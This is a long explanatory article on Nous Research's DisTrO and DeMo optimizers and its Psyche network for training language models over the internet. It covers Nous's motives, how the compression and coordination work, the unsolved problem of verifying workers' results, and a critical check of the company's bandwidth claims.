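# Nous Research's DisTrO, DeMo and Psyche: training AI over the internet as a challenge to centralized labs

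## Why Nous Research wants AI trained outside the large labs

Nous Research is a US company that releases open-source AI models and builds software for training them on machines spread across the internet. It calls its family of training methods DisTrO, short for "Distributed Training Over-the-Internet", and its network for joint training runs Psyche. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta train their largest models in data centers with many thousands of processors. Nous argues that people outside those companies could do comparable work by pooling existing hardware, which would give more people control over AI. Its argument starts from a technical obstacle, the amount of data that processors exchange while training a model together.

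### Why large training runs happen in one place

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and calculates which way and how strongly to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. These corrections, one number per parameter, make up the gradient. A procedure called an optimizer (AdamW is the standard one for language models) then uses the gradient to update the parameters, and the next step begins.

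One graphics processor, or GPU, would need far too long for this, so engineers divide the text among many. In data-parallel training, the most common arrangement, every worker holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the data. A worker here means one machine, or one site that acts as a single machine. Each worker $i$ arrives at its own gradient $g_i$, and the copies stay identical only if all of them apply the same correction. In its simplest form the update is

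$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where $w$ stands for the parameters, $\eta$ for the size of the step and $N$ for the number of workers. The operation that gives every worker the sum or average of all the gradients is the all-reduce. In the standard setup it happens at every step, and no worker can update its model until it has finished.

A model with 1.2 billion parameters is small by current standards, but at 2 bytes per gradient entry, each worker has 2.4 gigabytes to share at every step. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the algorithm from which DisTrO grew, gives almost exactly that figure for AdamW on a model of this size. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a home connection with an upload speed of 10 megabits per second. At that speed, sending one gradient would take 32 minutes.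 When the same team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, on 32 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, a whole step took about two and a half seconds. Their run had 25,000 steps, so the uploads alone would take about a year and a half over the home connection.

Inside a data center, the problem nearly disappears. Jeffrey Quesnelle, Nous's chief executive, said in an interview that GPUs there are linked at 3.2 terabits per second (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 841 transcript*, 2025). At that speed, 2.4 gigabytes take about 6 milliseconds to send. But such links are expensive and only work over short distances, and the traffic grows in proportion to the size of the model. For the largest models, it reaches terabytes per step, according to the DeMo paper.

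This is why builders have packed GPUs together, and why the entry price includes land, power and cooling as well as chips. The DisTrO report concludes that only governments and large technology companies in wealthy countries can afford to train large models. However, training is no longer always confined to one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that developers have trained several frontier models across more than one data center, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that large companies could join smaller sites in different grid regions when no single site can get enough electricity. In both cases, companies spread their own runs over their own sites, whereas Nous wants to train on machines that belong to many different owners and communicate over the public internet.

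### The company

Nous began in 2022 as a group of volunteers who met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter, according to Schwartz's (2025) Fortune article, *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*. PrivacyTools, a wiki, dates the formal founding to 2023 and names four founders: Quesnelle, Karan Malhotra, Shivani Mitra and a developer who goes by "Teknium". Bowen Peng, the chief scientist, is the first author of both the DisTrO report and the DeMo paper. Quesnelle recalls that when ChatGPT appeared, open-source AI's lag felt almost insurmountable, and people on the Discord server, some of whom had day jobs at AI companies, set out to see how much of ChatGPT they could reproduce.

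Nous Research made its name with Hermes, a series of chat models that anyone can download. It built the early ones from models that other companies had already put through pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training on general text. Nous then gave them post-training, a much shorter second stage that shaped how they behave. Hermes 3, from August 2024, is a reworking of Meta's Llama 3.1, as Interconnects' *On Nous Hermes 3 and classifying a "frontier model"* describes. The newsletter called Nous one of the most popular "fine-tuning labs", a compliment that also fairly reflected that Nous could not yet pre-train its own models.

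In April 2025 Paradigm, a venture firm that specializes in cryptocurrency, supplied nearly all of a $50 million funding round for Nous, which then had about twenty employees and had previously raised about $20 million. The round valued Nous at $1 billion. This was a "token valuation", based on a cryptocurrency token that Nous had not yet decided whether to issue. By July 2026 Nous was finalizing a round of at least $75 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, according to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026).

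Nous Research released its work on distributed training in quick succession. Its list of releases gives August 26, 2024 as the date of the DisTrO report and November 29 as the date of the DeMo paper. Diederik Kingma, a member of OpenAI's founding team, co-wrote the DeMo paper. In December 2024, Nous carried out a 15-billion-parameter training run on hardware from five partners in the United States and Europe, which VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model* covered while it was under way. Nous announced Psyche in January 2025 and opened its testnet, a trial version of the network, on May 14, 2025.

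### The case Nous makes

Nous's strongest argument is that if it can only rework the models Meta gives away, Meta can stop releasing them at any time. In the podcast *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024), Quesnelle asked, "What if we don't get Llama 4?" He said the closed companies would keep improving and Nous would be "dead in the water". Nous could not make its own Llama 4 because it did not have 20,000 H100s. It did have a large community whose members were willing to lend their GPUs, but they were connected only by the internet. Nous developed DisTrO to try to make that connection good enough for training.

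Meta did release Llama 4, in April 2025, but the worry continued. In October, Quesnelle was asking about Llama 5 and described reliance on a large corporation's goodwill as a house of cards. Nous has since found other suppliers, and built Hermes 4.3 on Seed-OSS-36B, another company's open model. Free models are still available, but Nous still relies on other companies to provide them.

A second complaint is about how large companies align their models, which means training them to behave as the developer intends, including what they decline to do. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the post that introduced Psyche's architecture, warns that centralization nearly guarantees systems that follow "a closed entity's vision for 'alignment.'" The academic paper *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that alignment lets developers decide which views a model reproduces and which it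 suppresses, and that the effect spreads because other companies build their products on the same few models. Nous prefers "neutrally aligned" models, by which Quesnelle means models that take their direction from the user. When asked whether such a model would explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, he said that the knowledge is already public and compared open AI to the printing press. That comparison fits a model that provides instructions better than one that can also write and run programs for anyone who uses it.

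This complaint also gives less support to internet training than Nous implies. VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* reported that Hermes 4, released in August 2025, answered 57.1% of the questions on a test Nous designed to measure refusals, compared with about 17% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Nous got that result by post-training Llama on 192 GPUs. Anyone who dislikes a company's alignment can change much of it this way as long as someone keeps publishing models, which raises Quesnelle's question about Llama again.

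Another reason is idle hardware. Quesnelle estimates that the largest cloud providers keep only about half their GPUs busy, and notes that customers who reserve GPUs pay for them whether they use them or not. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* adds that the stock of idle machines grows as the biggest buyers move to newer chips. Psyche lets owners join a run when their machines are free and leave when better-paid work turns up. Willison (2024), in *NousResearch/DisTrO*, thought this might make possible something like SETI@home, the project in which volunteers lent their home computers to the search for extraterrestrial signals. But Malhotra of Nous told Fortune that only people with access to data centers could take part at first.

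Nous also wants runs that no one can shut down. Quesnelle can imagine a time when every data center needs a license, and he does not want training runs to have a single point of failure. Nous calls this censorship resistance, but it would also deprive regulators of a means of control. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that governments can control AI through computing hardware because hardware can be detected, can be withheld from users, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* observes that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that internet training will stay far behind the frontier. For anyone who thinks governments may one day need to stop a dangerous run, this part of Nous's program is a drawback.

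Nous's least contentious hope is for cheap experimentation. It imagines many groups of researchers testing ideas in parallel at small scale, with Psyche supplying more machines for the ideas that work well.

### Why a blockchain

Psyche uses Solana for coordination. Solana is a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep consistent without any one of them controlling it. Malhotra calls the founding team "crypto native", but he told Fortune that they hesitated to add a blockchain before the DisTrO research succeeded. He also said that AI researchers distrust crypto because it leaves "a lot of room for grift".

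Nous went ahead partly for practical reasons. Machines with different owners have to agree on who is taking part and which data each should process, and Nous did not want to settle this with a master computer of its own. It also needed a way to pay GPU owners in many countries. Malhotra wants people to treat lending a GPU "less as a donation but more as a transaction", and Quesnelle considers cryptocurrency the best means of paying across borders. He concedes that raising money was also part of the attraction.

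Another reason Malhotra gives is that a blockchain discourages participants from sending back bad data to poison the model. This reason is weaker, because a blockchain keeps its record consistent even when some of its computers fail or are run dishonestly, but it does not show whether a gradient in the record came from honest training. *Democratizing AI* itself calls practical verification an open problem.

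### Possible, cheaper, and a different distribution of power

Nous tends to make several claims together. *Democratizing AI* says that Psyche "makes it possible to train models at a fraction of the cost", with no loss of quality, and that no single entity will control the resulting models. The claims about cost, quality and control each need their own evidence.

The claim that such training is possible has the most support. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* treats the matter as settled by the network's first training run, for a 40-billion-parameter model named Consilience, and announces a move "from provability to performance". That is reasonable as long as the claim does not extend to frontier models, since the largest internet-trained models Epoch AI examined had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models.

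*Democratizing AI* explains that idle GPUs are cheap because their owners would otherwise earn nothing from them, but it gives no prices. The discount shrinks when demand for GPUs rises. DisTrO does not reduce the amount of computing, so any saving has to come from cheaper machines and connections. In the DisTrO report's test, training took 19.8 hours with the new optimizer and 17.1 hours with the standard one, on the same number of GPUs.

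The claim about power gives the project its purpose, but it is also the hardest to defend. Open models had already spread access widely before Psyche existed. When Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1, Interconnects judged that the barrier to specialized work at the frontier was lower than ever. Nous, which had no large data center, was among the first to benefit. Nous can fairly reply that this access was on Meta's terms, and that only the ability to pre-train gives independence.

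But pooling GPUs doesn't give their owners a say in how the model is made. For Consilience, Nous chose the architecture and the 20 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. Although it wanted a model "representative of the entirety of the creative output of humanity", it removed some of the less common languages from one of the datasets. That may have been a sensible engineering choice, but the GPU owners had no evident part in it. Quesnelle likewise says that models are still made by "a team of experts", and that these experts lack computing power.

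Computing is also only one of the things that concentrate the industry. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* lists cloud infrastructure, specialized chips, data, talent and routes to market along with computing. Training over the internet eases the shortage of computing but leaves most of the other factors unchanged. Large companies can also use low-communication methods to link data centers they already own. Nous has published Psyche's code, so another group with its own experts and funding could organize a run with different data and goals. If the network can gather enough machines, more organizations could pre-train a large model. The people who lend the machines would gain a say only if those organizations gave them one.

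## How DeMo compresses updates and how Psyche coordinates the machines

DeMo, short for Decoupled Momentum Optimization, is the algorithm from which the DisTrO family of optimizers grew. Nous Research sums up DisTrO in one short rule:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, Q_t$$

This is the update from ordinary data-parallel training, except that $Q_t$ replaces the average of all the workers' gradients. $Q_t$ is an approximation that the workers assemble from much shorter messages.

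### One step of DeMo

A DeMo step begins like any other, with each worker $i$ computing a gradient $G_t^i$. But DeMo leaves out the all-reduce that would normally come next. Instead, the worker adds the gradient to its own momentum, a running total in which older gradients gradually fade:

$$M_t^i = \beta M_{t-1}^i + G_t^i$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how fast past gradients fade from the momentum. Peng and colleagues set it to 0.999 by default, so a gradient still has about 37% of its original weight after 1,000 steps. Because every worker trains on different data, the workers' momenta diverge, which is the "decoupling" in DeMo's name.

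The momentum has one entry per parameter, so sending all of it would save nothing. To shrink it, the worker cuts each matrix into blocks of 64 × 64 entries and applies a discrete cosine transform to each block $B$:

$$C = P B P^{\top}$$

Here $P$ is a fixed 64 × 64 matrix whose rows are cosine waves of increasing frequency. The result $C$ has 4,096 numbers, just as $B$ does. Each of these coefficients measures how much of one wave pattern the block contains. This step loses no information, because the inverse transform recovers $B$ exactly.

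JPEG image compression uses the same transform. Neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so slow waves describe most of the picture and JPEG can discard much of the detail in the fast ones. Nous uses this comparison to explain DeMo, but notes that JPEG always discards detail at the same high-frequency positions. If DeMo did that, some kinds of correction would consistently get less weight, which would bias the training. DeMo therefore keeps the $k$ largest coefficients in each block, whatever their frequency. *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, an announcement by LambdaClass, a software company that helps develop Psyche, describes the method as sending "only a few low-frequency components", which fits JPEG better than DeMo.

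The worker sends the values of the $k$ coefficients along with their positions. It also converts them back into ordinary momentum entries and subtracts these from its own momentum:

$$M_t^i \leftarrow M_t^i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{DCT}^{-1}(\hat{C}_t^i)$$

where $\hat{C}_t^i$ contains only the coefficients it sent. With $\alpha = 1$, the worker removes everything it has just communicated, and the unsent part waits for later steps. Suppose the smallest coefficient to make the cut has a size of 5, and another coefficient grows by 1 at each step. The worker holds that one back at first, but after five or six steps it is large enough to send. Older compression methods also saved up what they had not sent, but they needed a separate store for it. DeMo uses the momentum for both purposes, which saves GPU memory.

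Finally, every worker collects the coefficients from all the others and combines them. If several workers have sent the same coefficient, they average its values, as LambdaClass' *Introducing DeMo* explains. The inverse transform then gives a shared momentum $M_t^*$, and each worker updates its copy of the model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(\mathrm{sign}(M_t^*) + \lambda w_t\right)$$

The term with $\lambda$ is weight decay, a standard technique that gently pulls parameters toward zero. Otherwise, every parameter moves up or down by the same amount $\eta$, regardless of the size of its entry in $M_t^*$. All the workers start from the same lists of coefficients, so they compute practically the same update.

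To use DeMo in an existing PyTorch training program, a programmer only has to switch off the normal gradient all-reduce, according to the notes accompanying Peng and colleagues' code. Nous says compression and decompression take less than 1% of training time.

### Why the transform and the subtraction matter

Peng and colleagues tested these parts of the method by changing or removing them and retraining a 300-million-parameter model. The model learned clearly less well when they skipped the transform and sent the largest momentum entries directly. Without the transform, a worker's message with $k = 8$ covers only 8 of a block's 4,096 parameters. With the transform, each coefficient describes a cosine wave across the whole block, so even a short message adjusts nearly all the parameters.

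Replacing the cosine waves with a random matrix, freshly drawn at each step, worked marginally better. This weakens the JPEG comparison, because a random matrix has no low or high frequencies and gains nothing from smoothness. The first version of DeMo rested partly on a conjecture that the fast-moving parts of the momentum are strongly correlated from one entry to the next, much as neighboring pixels are. The correlation may exist, but the experiment suggests that DeMo does not depend on it. Spreading each message over many parameters seems to matter more. The paper still favors the cosine transform because a worker can compute its matrix once, before training begins.

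The subtraction turned out to be just as necessary. Momentum changes slowly, so without subtraction the same coefficients remain the largest and the worker keeps sending them. Subtracting nothing ($\alpha = 0$) hurt training badly, but subtracting a fifth of what was sent ($\alpha = 0.2$) gave better results than subtracting all of it ($\alpha = 1$). With $\alpha = 0.2$, the worker can send a large coefficient several times, shrinking it a little each time, while others overtake it.

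SparseLoCo, a later method described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), saves unsent changes in much the same way as DeMo. Each worker trains alone for many steps and then works out the total change to its model, known as a pseudo-gradient. It adds this to a store that fades over time, sends the largest entries in the store and subtracts them from it. Saving unsent changes therefore also works when workers communicate far less often than in DeMo.

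Peng and colleagues prove that DeMo converges, meaning that the gradient shrinks toward zero as training goes on. However, the rate they derive requires $\beta$ to get smaller as the run gets longer, whereas values of 0.995 and 0.999 worked best in their tests, so the evidence that DeMo works in practice comes from the experiments.

### Where the bytes go

For the same 300-million-parameter model with $k = 8$, Peng and colleagues report that each GPU sent 7.49 megabytes per step with DeMo and 636.9 with AdamW. That is a reduction by a factor of 85, less than the factor of 512 expected from keeping 8 of every 4,096 numbers.

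The paper does not give the cost of a single entry, but simple division gives a good estimate. The model has about 320 million parameters, not counting the table that represents its vocabulary. AdamW's 636.9 megabytes therefore come to about 2 bytes per parameter. DeMo divides the same parameters into some 78,000 blocks and sends 8 coefficients from each, or about 625,000 in all, so its 7.49 megabytes come to about 12 bytes per coefficient. Each number that DeMo sends costs six times as much as one in an ordinary gradient:

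$$512 \times \frac{2}{12} \approx 85$$

The extra data comes largely from the positions. An ordinary gradient lists every entry in a fixed order, so the receiver knows which parameter each number belongs to, but a DeMo message has to include each coefficient's position. Twelve bytes would be consistent with an 8-byte position and a 4-byte value. That is far more space than a position needs, since 12 bits are enough to number 4,096 positions. Tighter packing could have saved much more data without changing the training.

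With $k = 8$, each worker training the 1.2-billion-parameter model in the same paper sends 27.58 megabytes per step. On the 10-megabit home connection from the DisTrO report, that upload takes 22 seconds instead of 32 minutes, which is still about nine times as long as a whole step took in the DisTrO test. The 22 seconds also excludes downloads, which grow with the number of workers.

A smaller $k$ would cut traffic further, and language models seem to tolerate this well. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports that stronger compression made a ResNet, a type of network best known for image recognition, perform worse. A transformer, the type behind today's language models, did about equally well at every setting tested. The paper attributes the small differences to noise and only guesses at why transformers are so robust.

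### What Psyche changed

In plain DeMo, a worker has to wait for everyone's coefficients before it can start the next step. Psyche lets it keep training while the latest results are still being sent. During step 2, for example, a worker applies the update from step 0 and computes update 2 while the results of step 1 are in transit. This keeps the GPU busy, but the model it works with is always one update out of date.

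Nous expects this to become more effective as models grow. It argues that message size grows more slowly than parameter count, so computation will take up more of each step and eventually hide the communication entirely. In the DeMo results at a fixed $k$, however, both parameter count and message size grew about 3.7 times between the 300-million and the 1.2-billion-parameter model. Nous's argument would hold if larger models could use a smaller $k$, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

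Psyche also has an option to send only the sign of each coefficient, along with its position. DeMo already takes signs at the end of a step, after the workers have combined their results, but with this option each worker takes them before sending anything. According to Nous, the sizes of the coefficients carry practically no additional useful information, and dropping them makes the messages more than three times smaller. If the 12 bytes in the DeMo experiments were 8 for the position and 4 for the value, dropping the values would save only about a third, so Psyche probably also stores positions more compactly.

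### How a Psyche run works

A training run needs something to organize the machines as well as smaller messages. On Psyche, the coordinator does this. It is a smart contract, a program that runs on the Solana blockchain according to fixed rules. It keeps a list of participants, moves the run from phase to phase and provides the random numbers that determine who does what. The machines that do the training are called clients. A data provider supplies the text, either from a server or from copies that the clients keep.

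Each client needs enough hardware to train a full copy of the model. LambdaClass gives gaming PCs as an example of what people could contribute. Gaming PCs may be enough for small models, but Nous designed its 40-billion-parameter Consilience to fit on a single Nvidia HGX or DGX, a server with several data-center GPUs. The company behind iroh, Psyche's networking software, likewise describes the participants as data center operators. iroh's *Use Case* puts the required bandwidth at 1 gigabit per second per machine, a hundred times the speed of the home connection above.

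Psyche divides a run into epochs of, for example, 500 steps. (In machine learning, "epoch" usually means one pass through all the training data.) At the start of an epoch, the coordinator waits until enough clients have connected. During a warmup phase before training, the clients download the current model, either from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, or piece by piece from other clients. At each training step, the coordinator supplies a random seed that determines each client's share of the data, and the clients compute and exchange their results.

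Some clients also act as witnesses, which use a Bloom filter, a compact way of recording a set, to tell the coordinator which results have arrived. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To record a result, the witness puts it through several hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. Anyone can later check whether a result was recorded by repeating the calculation. If any of its bits is 0, the witness never recorded it. If all are 1, the witness almost certainly did, though other results may have set the same bits by coincidence. Nous accepts these occasional errors because the filters use few resources.

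If enough witnesses report, the run moves on to the next step. At the end of the epoch, or earlier if too few clients or witnesses remain, it enters a cooldown phase in which some clients save the model and upload it. Owners can add or withdraw machines between epochs, when this disrupts training least. If a machine crashes without warning and enough clients report that it has stopped responding, the coordinator removes it and the others train on the data it missed.

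Very little of this traffic goes through the blockchain. Solana stores the list of participants, the current phase, the witnesses' reports and the address of the latest saved model. The model itself and the training text are stored elsewhere, and machines send training results directly to each other. A client announces a new result in a short message that spreads from neighbor to neighbor, and the others use the identifier in it to download the file.

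Nous Research's claim that its runs have "no human intermediary" is fair as a description of the scheduling, but the runs also use services that particular companies operate. About one connection in ten cannot go directly between machines and has to pass through a relay. Nous has five relays, which iroh's developers host. Hugging Face stores the saved models, although clients can get them from each other instead.

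### Why honest work is hard to check

A witness can show that a result arrived, but not that the client did the training properly. A client could send random numbers to earn a reward without doing the work, or try to steer the model. Nous's verification plans rely on having another client repeat the work and comparing the results, but two machines that both do the work correctly will rarely produce exactly the same result.

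Part of the problem is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, for instance, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Different GPUs may add numbers in different orders, and training repeats such operations billions of times.

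DisTrO introduces more variation. Workers never average their uncompressed data, so Nous expects their copies of the model to differ very slightly. A tiny difference can decide which coefficient takes the last place in the top $k$. Each worker's momentum also carries traces of the data that worker has processed over hundreds of earlier steps, so a checker who repeats only the latest piece of work with a different momentum might honestly choose different coefficients.

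Nous therefore wants to test whether two results are similar enough and has proposed three measures. The Jaccard index divides the number of elements that two sets share by the number that appear in either. If two workers each send 8 coefficients from a block and have 7 positions in common, the index is 7/9, or about 0.78. It ignores order and size, so a cheat could keep the right elements and shuffle them. Manhattan distance adds up the differences between values, but a cheat could make some differences larger and others smaller without changing the total. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two results disagree. Nous hopes that it would be hard to fake a result that passes all three tests. If clients send only signs, though, Manhattan and Hamming distance measure nearly the same thing, because there are no sizes to compare.

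It is also unclear how much difference between results to allow. A strict limit would reject honest clients, while a loose one would let an attacker alter the model slightly at every step. Nous has said that only experiments can show how much influence an attacker could gain this way. In 2025, Nous called practical verification an open problem and had only a theoretical model, while LambdaClass described the similarity measures as "being explored".

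Nous has since extended Psyche to train other types of model, run several projects in parallel and fine-tune existing models, but its announcement of these changes does not mention verification. The introduction to Psyche's documentation says the system "will ensure" a consistent model among participants who do not trust each other, through "consensus mechanisms, game theory, and careful protocol design", but this is a statement of intent rather than a method. As a simpler safeguard in the meantime, Nous planned to start the testnet with approved machines only.

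Other developers have tried to avoid the problem by checking whether a contribution helps the model, rather than whether the worker followed instructions exactly. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduces such a system, called Gauntlet, for networks that anyone can join. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes how a rival network used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model. A validator applies a worker's pseudo-gradient to the model and measures how much the error falls on a small sample of text. If the error falls more on other data than on the data assigned to the worker, the worker gets a negative score, because it probably did not train on its assigned data.

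Gauntlet does not require two machines to produce the same numbers, so rounding matters much less. But an update that lowers the error on a small sample can still damage the model in ways the test misses, and the validator has considerable power because it chooses whose work to include in each round. Such tests would also add more overhead in Psyche, because its workers exchange results at every step, whereas a pseudo-gradient sums up many steps of training.

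## Whether the bandwidth claims hold up

Nous's best-known figure, an 857-fold cut in traffic, comes from a single experiment in the DisTrO report of August 2024. Peng and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters twice on 105 billion tokens, once with AdamW and the usual all-reduce, and once with a DisTrO version of AdamW. Both runs used 32 GPUs and the same settings.

| | AdamW with all-reduce | DisTrO |
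|---|---|---|
| Data each GPU receives per step | 74.4 GB | 86.8 MB |
| Final loss (lower is better) | 2.449 | 2.373 |
| Training time | 17.1 hours | 19.8 hours |

DisTrO took 16% longer than the AdamW baseline but produced a slightly better model, which also scored higher on five of six standard benchmarks. To check the baseline, Nous compared both models with TinyLlama, an open model of similar size, after the same amount of training. TinyLlama and the AdamW model scored similarly, so the baseline seems to have been a normal run.

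The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from much smaller messages. It does not show that training works over home connections, because Nous only calculated how long it would take to send the messages over a home connection.

### How large a saving Nous claimed

A factor of 857 is just under three orders of magnitude. Nous claims "four to five" in the report's abstract, or 10,000 to 100,000, and applies that range to both pre-training and fine-tuning in the introduction. In the closing discussion, it says preliminary tests suggested a factor of 1,000 to 3,000 for pre-training with well-chosen settings, and up to 10,000 for post-training and fine-tuning, but it published no data for either. Even if the fine-tuning figure is right, it only reaches the bottom of the range in the abstract.

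Nous's code repository made a smaller claim, of "three to four orders of magnitude". Willison quoted it one day after the date of the report, so it was not a later retreat. The wording was still there in December, in the copy held by an open-source software index, Ecosyste.ms' *DisTrO*.

The press mostly repeated the large numbers. VentureBeat called DisTrO a "seemingly massive breakthrough" and printed both the 857-fold figure and the "four to five orders" without noting the discrepancy. It also described the 857 as an "efficiency increase", although training had become slower. DailyAI's *The future of AI training* called the approach game-changing. Other commentators were more careful. Clark wrote in issue 384 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI* that DisTrO "could be a big deal, or could be a nothingburger". Willison qualified his hopes for it with "If DisTrO works as advertised".

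Outsiders had little information for judging the claims because Nous had not explained how DisTrO compressed its messages, and said that it did not fully understand why the method worked so well. On December 2, Nous added the DeMo paper and code to the repository, but still listed DisTrO's own paper and code as "Coming Soon". No named researcher seems to have published a detailed critique in 2024. The main objections come from later papers and from Nous's own figures.

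### What the 857-fold figure compares

According to a footnote in the DisTrO report, Nous arrived at 74.4 gigabytes by taking the traffic of ordinary training to be roughly the size of the model multiplied by the number of GPUs. One gradient is 2.4 gigabytes, and 31 × 2.4 is 74.4, as if each GPU received a complete gradient from each of the other 31. Nous counted DisTrO's traffic the same way, as 31 messages of 2.8 megabytes. The 31 cancels out, so 857 is the size of one gradient divided by the size of one message.

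But an all-reduce doesn't need to deliver every gradient to every worker. In the common ring version, the workers form a circle and divide their gradients into $N$ pieces, where $N$ is the number of workers. Each worker passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum along. After $N-1$ passes, each worker has the complete total for one piece, and another $N-1$ passes distribute the finished pieces to everyone. For a gradient of size $G$, each worker receives

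$$2\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,G$$

which comes to 4.65 gigabytes for 32 workers. DisTrO's 86.8 megabytes is about 54 times less. Nous does not make this comparison, but it follows from the figures in its report. With DisTrO, each worker receives $N-1$ messages of size $m$, so the saving on downloads is

$$\frac{2G}{N m}$$

The saving shrinks as more workers join. The next table extends the calculation to other numbers of workers, assuming each message stays at 2.8 megabytes and every worker downloads at 100 megabits per second, the speed in Nous's example.

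| Workers | DisTrO download per step | Ring all-reduce download per step | Saving | DisTrO download time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 MB | 4.2 GB | 214-fold | 1.6 seconds |
| 32 | 87 MB | 4.65 GB | 54-fold | 6.9 seconds |
| 100 | 277 MB | 4.75 GB | 17-fold | 22 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2.8 GB | 4.8 GB | 1.7-fold | 3.7 minutes |

With more than about 1,700 workers, each machine would download more data using DisTrO than using a ring all-reduce. A project with thousands of home users, like the one Willison imagined, could therefore lose all of DisTrO's savings on downloads.

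Even with 32 workers, a home connection would slow training considerably. Nous says the download would take "only" 6.94 seconds, but a whole step in its experiment took about 2.9 seconds. If downloads overlapped perfectly with computation, the GPUs would still be idle more than half the time, and the run would take 48 hours instead of 20. That is far better than ordinary training, where uploads alone would take a year and a half. A slower GPU would spend less time idle, because more of the download would happen while it was computing.

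The 857-fold figure describes uploads better, if a server relays the messages. Each worker then uploads its 2.8 megabytes once, which takes 2.24 seconds at 10 megabits per second. Without a server, each worker has to send its message to 31 others, which takes 69 seconds. Nous mentions both arrangements but bases its delay estimate on the one with a server. Nous may have assumed too slow a connection, since Epoch AI puts typical consumer upload speeds at around 60 megabits per second.

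A central server could also limit the size of downloads. In the DeMo paper's pseudocode, the server combines all the coefficients and sends back only the sign of each momentum entry. At one bit per parameter, each download would be about 150 megabytes for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, however many workers took part. But every step would then depend on that server, and Nous wants to avoid a single point of failure.

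### The smaller claim in the DeMo paper

In their DeMo paper, revised for ICLR 2026, Peng and colleagues use a more realistic baseline. They count what each GPU sends, which for AdamW is one gradient per step, and on that basis claim an 85-fold reduction.

The claimed bandwidth reduction is cautious for uploads. When each worker sent two coefficients per block, the 1.2-billion-parameter model's traffic fell to 6.89 megabytes, about 350 times less than with AdamW, and the model still scored at least as well as with AdamW on all three benchmarks in the paper. With one coefficient per block, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, dropped to 41%, compared with 43% for AdamW.

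A large saving on uploads can come with a small saving on downloads, or none. The experiments used 64 GPUs, and in the exchange the paper describes, each GPU would receive 63 messages. With eight coefficients per block, that is about 1.7 gigabytes per step, compared with 4.8 for a ring all-reduce. With 32 coefficients, it is about 7 gigabytes, more than ordinary training needs. This does little harm inside a data center.

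Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on uploads and that downloads grow with the number of workers, a limitation they say every method based on top-k selection shares. They respond that DeMo is meant mainly for a few data centers in different places. Each center would train in the ordinary way internally and act as one large worker toward the others.

That answers the technical objection well. With five sites and DisTrO's message size, each site would download only 11 megabytes per step, about 340 times less than with a ring all-reduce. But it also narrows the project. The August report referred to consumer-grade connections and a "fully decentralized and permissionless network", whereas a large company could also assemble a handful of data centers.

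### Whether compression costs quality

The main evidence that DeMo does not harm the model comes from the same paper's long training runs, on 100 billion tokens. At both model sizes, DeMo with eight or more coefficients per block equaled or beat AdamW on every benchmark. On the larger model, DeMo with 32 coefficients scored 48% on HellaSwag, compared with 43% for AdamW, and 55% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 51%.

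Throwing away most of each update is unlikely to make a model better, so DeMo's better results in the long runs may be partly due to how the AdamW baseline was set up. For those runs, Peng and colleagues used the learning rate, or step size, that the developers of their training framework recommended for AdamW, because a full search would have cost too much. In shorter runs with the 300-million-parameter model, they tried eight learning rates and five values of another setting. After that tuning, AdamW did better than DeMo for the same number of updates, and Muon, a newer optimizer, did better than AdamW.

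The paper nevertheless concludes that DeMo causes "no noticeable slowdown in convergence", which fits the long runs better than the tuned ones. The tuned comparison is fairer to AdamW, but it may understate how well Nous's approach works on larger models. In August 2024, Nous reported that models of 50 million and 300 million parameters learned less well with DisTrO, and that 1.2 billion was the smallest size that worked consistently. It also suspected that larger models could be trained with more compression. Testing this would require a tuned comparison at 1.2 billion parameters or more. Until then, it is safer to regard DeMo as a method that sacrifices a little quality per step to greatly reduce traffic.

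### An independent test

*DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of DeMo at the University of Southern Denmark. It begins with three caveats. Every GPU has to hold the whole model, which rules out the largest models. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of GPUs. Nous had also left open many choices about what to send and how to configure the method.

Their version, FlexDeMo, deals with the first caveat and eases the second. It splits each copy of the model among the GPUs of one node, which is a machine or group of machines with fast internal links. Each GPU then exchanges coefficients only with the GPUs in other nodes that hold the same part of the model. Traffic between nodes grows with the number of nodes, much as it would under Nous's plan to treat each data center as one worker.

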